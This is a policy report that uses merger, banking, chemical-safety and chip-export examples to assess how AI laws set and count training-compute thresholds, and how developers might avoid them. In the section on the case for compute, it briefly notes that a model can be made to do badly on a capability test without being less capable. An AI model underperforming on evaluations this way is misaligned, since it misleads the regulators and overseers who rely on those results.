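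Some companies appear to have adjusted the price itself, despite the law's anti-avoidance clause. Wollmann had not tested for bunching at $50 million because buyers and sellers like round numbers, and 293 deals were at exactly that price. The threshold has since changed every year, which makes bunching easier to distinguish from a preference for round numbers. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more mergers than expected just below the thresholds. These deals tended to have terms that left more room to assign a low value. Afterwards, prices and profit margins rose at both the buyers and their competitors.

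### What happened to patients

Congress had exempted small mergers on the assumption that only large ones could do much harm. Mergers between dialysis clinics, which treat people whose kidneys have failed, are a clear exception. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose a clinic near home. If a town has two clinics worth $4 million each and one buys the other, competition there ends, even though the deal is far below the threshold. Medicare, the public health insurer, sets most prices, so clinics compete for patients through the quality of their care.

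Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* tracks about 4,000 ownership changes at American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, officials made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90% of cases. For unreported purchases, that share was close to zero, even when the purchase created a monopoly.

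Patients' health was stable before the unreported purchases that greatly reduced competition, and worsened soon afterwards. The survival rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, which means roughly a seventh more deaths. The hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out companies' spending on the notifications, but with roughly 2,000 unreported purchases, that spending would have to reach about $1 million per clinic to cancel the benefit. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond dialysis, because dialysis markets are unusually small and patients can't easily travel.

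Studies of two other medical fields found effects on prices:

- Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied companies that bought drugs competing with their own. After deals below the notification threshold, the price of the acquired drug rose by 60% on average. After larger deals it rose by 12%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. The researchers had to use the higher of two legal thresholds, so companies may have reported some of the deals they counted as unreported.
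- Asil, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Painful Bargaining*, studied investors that bought one anaesthesia practice and then added its local competitors. Prices rose by about 25% to 35% after the additional purchases, most of which were too small to require notification. They did not rise after the initial purchase, so the change of owner alone was not the cause. The researchers found no change in the quality of anaesthesia.

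The evidence outside medicine is less direct. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied listed companies, whose prices are hard to manipulate, and found less research spending and investment after unreported mergers than after reported ones. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* reports that the response to the 2001 change differed sharply between services and manufacturing and similar industries, so the medical results may not hold across the economy.

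Merger thresholds do badly on the four-question test because a company's price is a weak predictor of how much competition its sale will remove. The loss is also lasting, and officials often don't know about it.

### Loans that moved to other lenders

When a bank stops making a kind of loan, the borrower can often get the money from a nonbank, such as an investment fund. Nonbanks face fewer rules, but they have no insured deposits, and most can't borrow from the central bank in a crisis.

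*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) traced this movement with a confidential register of large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several lenders share each of these loans, so the paper could compare banks that had lent to the same borrower at the same time. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell their shares of the loans, especially of troubled loans, which require more capital, and nonbanks bought many of these shares. Nonbanks held about 23% of a loan on average, and 3.25 percentage points more when the capital of the loan's banks was one standard deviation lower.

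Weak banks might have been selling loans for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Irani and colleagues also looked at Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. The American version contained unexpected provisions that left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. Those banks also sold loans, and nonbanks again took them on.

In 2008, borrowers with more nonbank funding found it harder to renew their loans, and the prices of those loans fell further. The damage was greatest where the nonbanks could lose their own funding quickly, as hedge funds and securities dealers could. Nonbanks with stable funding bought loans during the crisis, but not enough to keep prices from falling. How a lender funds itself therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a bank. Irani and colleagues do not conclude whether the growth of nonbanks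 was bad overall, because nonbanks may also make credit cheaper in normal times.

Supervisory guidance can move loans in the same way. In 2013 American supervisors warned banks about leveraged lending, or lending to companies that already have a lot of debt. They said debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation would raise concerns in most industries. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified it. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

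The nonbanks did not have laxer lending policies than the banks. But they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. If so, banks were still indirectly exposed to the same companies.

Two of the three agencies behind the guidance withdrew it in December 2025, blaming it for a large fall in banks' share of leveraged lending, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC, OCC repeal guidance on leveraged lending* (2025). The study by Kim and colleagues supports the direction of that claim, but the agencies were defending a repeal, and nonbank lending has also grown for other reasons.

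Other lenders don't always replace the loans lost when banks avoid a threshold. Near the old $250 million threshold, other banks did not make up for the lost loans to poorer areas, so avoidance caused the harm that the community lending rules were meant to prevent.

### Why the public may prefer the risk outside banks

Moving risky loans out of insured banks and into investment funds may still benefit the public. If an insured bank fails, the deposit insurer may have to pay and the government may feel forced to rescue the bank, whereas a failed fund's losses usually fall on its investors.

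*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) gives this argument some support. It applies bank capital rules to private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, and finds a median capital ratio of 36%, far more than banks must hold.

Suppose a lender has made $100 million of loans and loses $20 million on them. A bank with $10 million of capital would be insolvent, and its depositors or their insurer would bear the other $10 million. A fund with $36 million from investors and $64 million borrowed from a bank would lose more than half of its investors' money, but could still repay its bank loan in full.

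The finding also challenges the idea that private credit grew because funds can hold less capital than banks. Chernenko and colleagues argue that banks find it more attractive to lend to a fund than to the medium-sized companies the fund lends to. Regulation contributes to this preference, because bank capital rules treat loans to well-capitalised funds fairly favourably, while a portfolio of risky company loans brings more supervision. Their result is compatible with that of Irani and colleagues, who studied a different market with a wider mix of lenders, some much more fragile.

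A fund that protects its own lenders can still hurt its borrowers. Chernenko and colleagues found that, in a stress scenario, cautious funds would reduce their debt by up to 10% by the second quarter, which could mean selling loans or refusing new ones. If many funds did so at once, companies could lose access to credit even if no bank failed.

The evidence is too limited to show which effect is larger. The losses of 2008 fell on a different group of nonbanks, and private credit has not been through a long recession at close to its present size. A regulator who cares mostly about deposit insurance has reason to welcome the move, but one who cares about the supply of credit in a crisis would first want to know how quickly the new lenders could lose their funding.

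### Chemicals stored on site

Chemical-safety rules use a better proxy, because the amount of a poisonous gas in a tank limits how much can escape. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program covers a plant if a single process contains more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of pure ammonia. Covered plants must estimate their worst possible release, and most must also have a prevention programme.

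The quantity compared with the threshold is the most the process contains at any time, so a company can't stay below it by emptying a tank on December 31. Tanks count together if they are connected or close enough for one accident to involve both. A company can still split its stock between tanks that are far apart, but this makes the largest single release smaller, which is part of the rule's purpose.

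A plant that keeps a smaller stock needs more frequent deliveries. Suppose a plant uses 120,000 pounds of ammonia a year and receives it in six loads of 20,000 pounds. To stay below the threshold, it switches to 15 loads of 8,000 pounds. The largest possible release from the tank falls by 60%, but workers now connect and disconnect the hoses two and a half times as often, with a chance of a leak each time.

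If the risk from the tank is proportional to the amount in it, and the risk from unloading is proportional to the number of deliveries, the tank risk falls by 60% and the unloading risk rises by 150%. Total risk then falls only if the tank was originally more than two and a half times as dangerous as the unloading. It probably was at a plant beside a school, because a burst tank could kill many people and most hose leaks are small. The change could increase total risk at a remote plant with an old unloading system.

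Some of the risk also moves to people who live along the delivery route. The plant no longer has to file a risk plan, although transport regulators supervise the trucks and the plant still has a general legal duty to operate safely. Changing the chemical can move risk too. A waterworks that replaces chlorine gas with bleach becomes safer for its neighbours, but the factory that makes the bleach still has to handle chlorine.

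There is little data on the net effect, partly because the threshold also determines which plants must report accidents. Covered plants must report their serious accidents from the previous five years, but a plant that drops below the threshold can leave the programme and stop reporting, so the programme's records don't show whether its accidents stopped. In 2020 the US Chemical Safety Board began requiring companies to report serious accidental releases regardless of how much they store. Researchers could use those reports to compare plants above and below the threshold, but they would also need to count accidents during road transport.

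## How AI compute thresholds are drawn and counted

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have AI laws with thresholds based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the three states use 10²⁶.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict each next token in a text, where a token is a short word or part of a word. For every token, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

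Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 10% below the EU threshold. The total would be just above the threshold with 17 trillion tokens (1.02 × 10²⁵), or with 15 trillion tokens and 112 billion parameters (1.008 × 10²⁵).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this approximation for large models that use all their parameters on every token. A company can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 21 days at half that speed, they perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If they actually averaged 56% of top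 speed, the total would exceed the threshold.

Companies may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Some allowance is unavoidable because companies have to make the first estimate before training starts, but this allowance is nearly three times the gap between the reported figure and the 10²⁵ threshold.

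### What the EU adds up

The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's later training of the same model | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
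| Training any earlier model whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a second model, with 200 billion parameters, generated 3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example, the count would rise by 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, at about two operations per parameter per token. The total would then be 1.02 × 10²⁵.

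If another company modifies the model, the guidelines normally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead. If the original model is in the strictest tier and the modification exceeds the limit, the modified model is in that tier too.

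This appears to leave a gap below the threshold. If a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to the 9 × 10²⁴ model, the resulting model has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the second company normally has no duties as a provider, and the first company never crossed the threshold. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

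### Entering the EU's strictest tier

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU amended the act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which marks those amendments, shows no change to the threshold.

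Providers count their own compute. They must estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total, because later training could push it over.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. It has to comply while it waits for the decision, which Apple and Microsoft did not have to do when they contested the designation of services under the Digital Markets Act. The provider can't succeed by pointing to its safety measures, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

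The provider's best argument is usually that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and this becomes easier to argue as the field advances. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it takes about a year and a half to go from the EU threshold of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so a model that only just crosses the threshold soon falls behind the leading ones.

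The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

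The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says its first choice is to hold technical discussions with providers.

### Three states and a revenue test

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same definition.

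New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered smaller models trained to imitate them (distilled models) if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped both cost tests and the distillation clause. None of the four current compute tests covers a model because of the model it was distilled from, as that clause could have.

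All three states put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that grows past that amount in March 2027 therefore becomes large in January 2028. Affiliates' revenue counts too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

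A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if it belongs to a company with $100 billion. If that company owns only 30% of the laboratory, the laboratory's status is less clear, because the definitions give no ownership percentage like the 25% in US banking law. The law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

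In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only use or host other companies' models do not qualify. The two states' definitions give no method for estimating total compute and don't mention synthetic data, so a developer could calculate a lower total under California's law than under the EU's rules.

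### How steep each step is

In all four places, the developer measures its own compute, its later training of the model counts, and running the finished model for customers does not. The main differences are in what happens at the threshold:

| Law | When the developer must know | What any developer must do after crossing | What large developers must also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Before the main training run, then throughout the model's life | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | No revenue tier |
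| California SB 53, 10²⁶ | When training starts | Publish a short report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, 10²⁶ | When training starts | Publish a similar report; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, 10²⁶ | When training starts | Publish a similar report; report incidents | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

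The EU threshold is the closest to a cliff, because all the systemic-risk duties begin together at 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a model just below it usually still has the lighter duties that begin at around 10²³ FLOP, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The cliff is less sharp because a provider can rebut the classification of a model just above the threshold, and regulators can designate a model just below it.

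Under state laws, the duties that come with crossing the threshold depend on the company's size. A start-up that trains its first frontier model only has to publish a short report and be ready to report incidents. A company with billions in revenue takes on the full set of duties at once. Compliance for its second frontier model should cost much less, because the company can extend its existing framework to the new model.

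None of the laws increases duties gradually with compute, whereas the Federal Reserve has proposed gradual increases for the G-SIB surcharge. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer at least 90 days after it becomes large before its first audit is due. A model can't leave a tier by shrinking, because its training compute never goes down.

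California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the state's definitions. It must favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

### The case for compute

Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can estimate compute before a model exists. Nobody can test a model's capabilities at that stage, and some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, are needed during training. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) adds that cloud companies could help verify the figure, because they can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data.

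Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim assumes an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which he calls optimistic. If the chips run at half speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $10 million and 10²⁶ about $100 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Few universities or small firms can spend that much, so the thresholds mostly don't apply to them. As computing gets cheaper, more of them could reach the thresholds.

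Heim's most important argument is that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable, but using less compute generally produces a weaker model if the training method stays the same. Training methods keep changing, however, which weakens this argument.

### The case against it

The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in two and a half years.

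Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a threshold over time depends on what they want it to cover. To cover only the most advanced models, they should raise it as those models grow. To cover every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities points towards the first aim, but a capability can remain dangerous after newer models surpass it.

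Training after the main run is a second problem. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, which is subject to these rules, compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4o correctly answered 48% of a set of difficult science questions, and the later o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems, answered 77%. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main run. The comparison is imperfect because o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o, and it used more compute per answer.

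All four laws count this later training, but they give each operation the same weight. The 9 × 10²⁴ model in the example could receive reasoning training that uses 10% as much compute as its main run and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold but perhaps far more capable. This matters less if developers use much more compute for reasoning training, since the total then rises too. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

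Distillation is harder to account for. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute. But counting the teacher's training in full could put a tiny model in the strictest tier because it learned from a very large one.

Finally, a model can do more if it has longer to work on each answer or has tools such as web search and a programming environment. Neither adds to its training compute, and both would be hard to count toward a threshold because a developer can't know before training how its customers will use the model.

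Even so, Epoch AI and its co-authors do not recommend abandoning compute. They expect the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most capable models, and they see it mainly as a way to pick out models for closer examination. The law journal article likewise recommends it as a first filter. Such a filter works better if officials can add the models it misses. The Commission can do so by designation, but the state definitions include no such power. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to pass another law.

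## What the evidence predicts for AI compute thresholds

AI developers have had little time to respond to compute thresholds, but chip makers have been responding to a similar limit since 2022.

### Chips designed to fit under export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The newer H100 scored about 15,800. Officials would normally refuse a licence to export a covered chip to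 China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

Nvidia lowered the transfer rate and kept the processing speed the same. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 GB/s to 400, Data Center Dynamics reports. The H800 followed, with about half the H100's transfer rate. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged that these chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Nvidia had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales in China when the first restrictions came, according to Fortune (2023).

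In October 2023 the government dropped the transfer rate from the test. The new test used the processing score and the chip's density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials wanted to cover chips that had fallen below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

| Rule | Chips covered | Nvidia's chips for China |
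|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, and a score of 4,800 or more | A800: 400 GB/s, score 4,992. H800: about half the H100's rate, score about 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800 or more; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20: score 2,368, density 2.9 |

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the new rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother making chips for China, because later rules would restrict those chips too. Within weeks, Nvidia had three new chips for China. One of them, the H20, had a performance score 1.3% below the limit. SemiAnalysis found that one of the three ran large language models faster than the H100. Running these models depends heavily on memory speed, which the rule did not limit.

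In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too. By the end of that year, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, President Trump had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, whose score is more than three times the limit. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed each application, and the government has collected a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its interim chief executive said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

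Like the Japanese carmakers that added a few kilograms to their models, Nvidia changed the measured attribute and kept what its customers wanted. AI developers have weaker reasons to do the same. Nvidia could not sell a chip above the limit in China, whereas a developer that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can still sell its model if it performs the required duties. Nvidia could slow a chip's links to other chips without losing much that customers wanted, while a developer that cuts training compute usually gets a worse model.

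### Models near the two thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so both counts must be higher now. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

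No cluster is visible just below either threshold. There is a small cluster just above 10²⁵, with six of the 25 models with numerical estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Near 10²⁶, the list has no models between 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶.

This is almost no evidence about avoidance, because the EU's duties began in August 2025, after the newest models on the list came out. It is more useful as a baseline from before the rules applied, like the pre-1995 bank sizes that Cespedes and colleagues used.

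The estimates are also too rough to show bunching. Many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a model 21% below the 10²⁵ threshold appeared to be 50% above it. Epoch AI also believes another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot rule out that they are above it.

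Suppose ten developers all stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If estimates with errors of this size were too high as often as too low, about five of the ten would land above the threshold, and about three would be wrong by a factor of 2.7 or more. The estimates would look like an ordinary spread even though the developers had bunched perfectly. Calculations from a model's size and training data are more accurate, but even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three.

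There are also few developers to observe. Epoch AI exhaustively searched the releases of only seven companies known to have enough hardware, and checked others briefly. With so few developers, one company's habits could create or hide a cluster of models just below a threshold.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their 90% ranges, with the medians in brackets:

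| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 (45) | 3–11 (7) |
| 2026 | 51–119 (77) | 12–38 (24) |
| 2028 | 103–306 (165) | 45–148 (81) |

Epoch AI's count of 33 models was already within the range forecast for the end of 2025 with half a year to go, and it would be 55 if all the uncertain cases were above the threshold. At 10²⁶, Grok 4 brought the known count to three in July 2025, the bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and from 10 to 80 under other assumptions. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

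Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted their model to those same years.

The paper also notes that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, an effect its forecast does not include. The forecast can therefore serve as a rough estimate of how many models would exceed the thresholds if no company avoided them. If the count in 2028 is well below the forecast of 103, avoidance is one possible reason, but a fall in AI investment would also lower the count.

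### Which developers will stay below

Leading developers will almost certainly keep crossing both thresholds, because staying below would cost them too much. In Alvero and colleagues' model, a bank that would like to be ten times the size of the threshold loses 67% of its profit by staying below it. The model describes banks and the figure is illustrative, but leading developers are in a similar position. They have enough computing power for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-sized training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The prediction would be wrong if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept its best model below 10²⁵ FLOP, or out of the EU to avoid the duties.

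Bunching is more likely among second-rank developers, whose preferred training run may be only slightly above a threshold. They would give up little by stopping short, and the fixed costs of compliance are a larger burden for a small company. Cohere, one of the smaller developers, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that developers might game compute thresholds instead of addressing risks. Sacks argued that a proposed 10²⁵ threshold in federal law would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded ones. Cohere had an interest in lighter rules, but both arguments fit the theory.

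In the EU, firms that modify other companies' models face a separate threshold, set at a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. A firm planning to use 4.2 × 10²⁴ would lose very little by cutting its compute by about 5% to stay below it.

The European Commission could test these predictions by comparing the compute totals that developers calculate for models released before and after enforcement began in August 2026. If second-rank models just above 10²⁵ remain as common as those just below, developers are not avoiding the threshold. The same comparison would work for modifications on either side of the one-third limit.

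There should be less bunching at 10²⁶, because the American state laws require little more than a short report from a developer with revenue of $500 million or less. If there is more, developers are probably not responding to the cost of the duties.

Any developer that bunches below the threshold should also do so only briefly. Leading developers' training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a developer at that pace that wanted 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year would want 6 × 10²⁵ next year. It would then probably cross the threshold by a wide margin, as many banks did at $10 billion. If a developer stayed just below the threshold for three years while its rivals kept growing, that would be evidence against this prediction.

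### What developers will dispute

Developers near a threshold will probably argue about what they have to count, as Zalando did about its visitors. In many cases, whether a model crosses the threshold could depend solely on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Epoch AI reports that generating this data took about 25% of the main training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Kimi K2's developer used AI to create whole training exercises, with tasks, tools and marking schemes, and existing counting rules don't clearly cover that work.

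A developer far above the threshold would not benefit from a recount, so it has more reason to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, much as Microsoft argued that Bing was unimportant to businesses. If developers within, say, 30% of the threshold also accepted their compute totals and argued mainly about capabilities, the prediction about counting would be wrong.

Some developers may report a total that is too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on reported compute. In France, false figures were common where officials did not check them. Lying is riskier for an AI developer, because its engineers and cloud supplier may know the true total and the Commission can demand records. Developers seem more likely to choose a permitted method that gives a lower total,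 since the EU accepts errors of up to 30%.

The method from the French study would work here too. Officials could compare the compute totals developers declare with a second record, such as a cloud company's logs. Honest errors would overstate compute about as often as they understated it. If developers were choosing calculation methods to stay below the threshold, unusually many errors would move a model from just above it to just below it.

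In the American states, the revenue test will lead to disputes about which companies count as affiliates, because the definitions of control give no percentage. A laboratory partly owned by a much larger company has good reason to argue that the owner doesn't control it. Investors may also limit their stakes or voting rights, as they do in banking. If several years pass without such disputes or changes in ownership, lawmakers can conclude that the vague definitions did little harm.

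Developers could also use window dressing to stay below a revenue threshold, because revenue starts again from zero each January, whereas training compute never falls. A developer on course for $503 million in 2027 could start a $5 million contract in January instead of December, finish the year at $498 million, and postpone the heavier duties from January 2028 to January 2029. If developers do this, those close to $500 million should have unusually low revenue in December and unusually high revenue in January. The pattern may be hard to find, because few companies will be that close and most are growing fast.

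### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks can't control their size exactly, but an AI developer plans its training in advance and can set the total compute to within a few percent. Models could therefore bunch much more sharply below a threshold than banks do, though detecting this would require accurate measurements of compute. The best evidence of avoidance may be in planning documents, which could show, for example, that a developer cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after its lawyers read the plan.

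A more serious difference is that a model can become more capable while its compute hardly changes. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion is at least no bigger. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek gave one of its models extra training in reasoning, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the extra training took only a fifth as much compute as the main run. The opposite also happens. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

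A developer that wants to stay below a threshold will look for ways to improve its model that use little training compute. It can also let the finished model do more computation for each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes a duty based on that computation. By the four-question test, avoiding a threshold in these ways would reduce the risk very little. Avoidance would reduce the risk more if it left the developer with a weaker model, but developers have strong reasons to prefer methods that keep the model capable.

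Having so few developers makes supervision easier, although it limits statistical analysis. Bank regulators need general rules because they oversee thousands of banks, but an AI regulator could talk to every developer near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and ask to see its plans.

### Remedies for compute rules

Averaging worked well against year-end cuts in banking, but it does not help with a total that only rises. It could make revenue harder for companies to manipulate, but it would delay coverage of fast-growing ones. A developer with revenue of $50 million, $200 million and $800 million in three successive years has a three-year average of $350 million, which would keep it out of the large tier even though its latest revenue was far above the threshold.

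Finer tiers would help more, especially in the EU, where all the systemic-risk duties begin at the same threshold. Lawmakers could require notification at 10²⁵ FLOP, full evaluations at 3 × 10²⁵ and outside audits at 10²⁶. In theory, more developers would then limit their compute to stay below a tier, but each would give up less compute. A developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would reach a new tier about every eight months, so each set of duties would have to build on the last.

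Proposals for international agreements on AI already use tiers, but some end in a ban on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that specify thresholds. Two would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. Another would start monitoring at 10²² and prohibit training above 10²⁴, and the fourth would simply prohibit training above 10²⁵. A developer that crosses a ban threshold would lose the whole project, as Nvidia lost the whole market. Such a threshold would therefore probably cause far more avoidance than the EU's threshold and would need much better verification.

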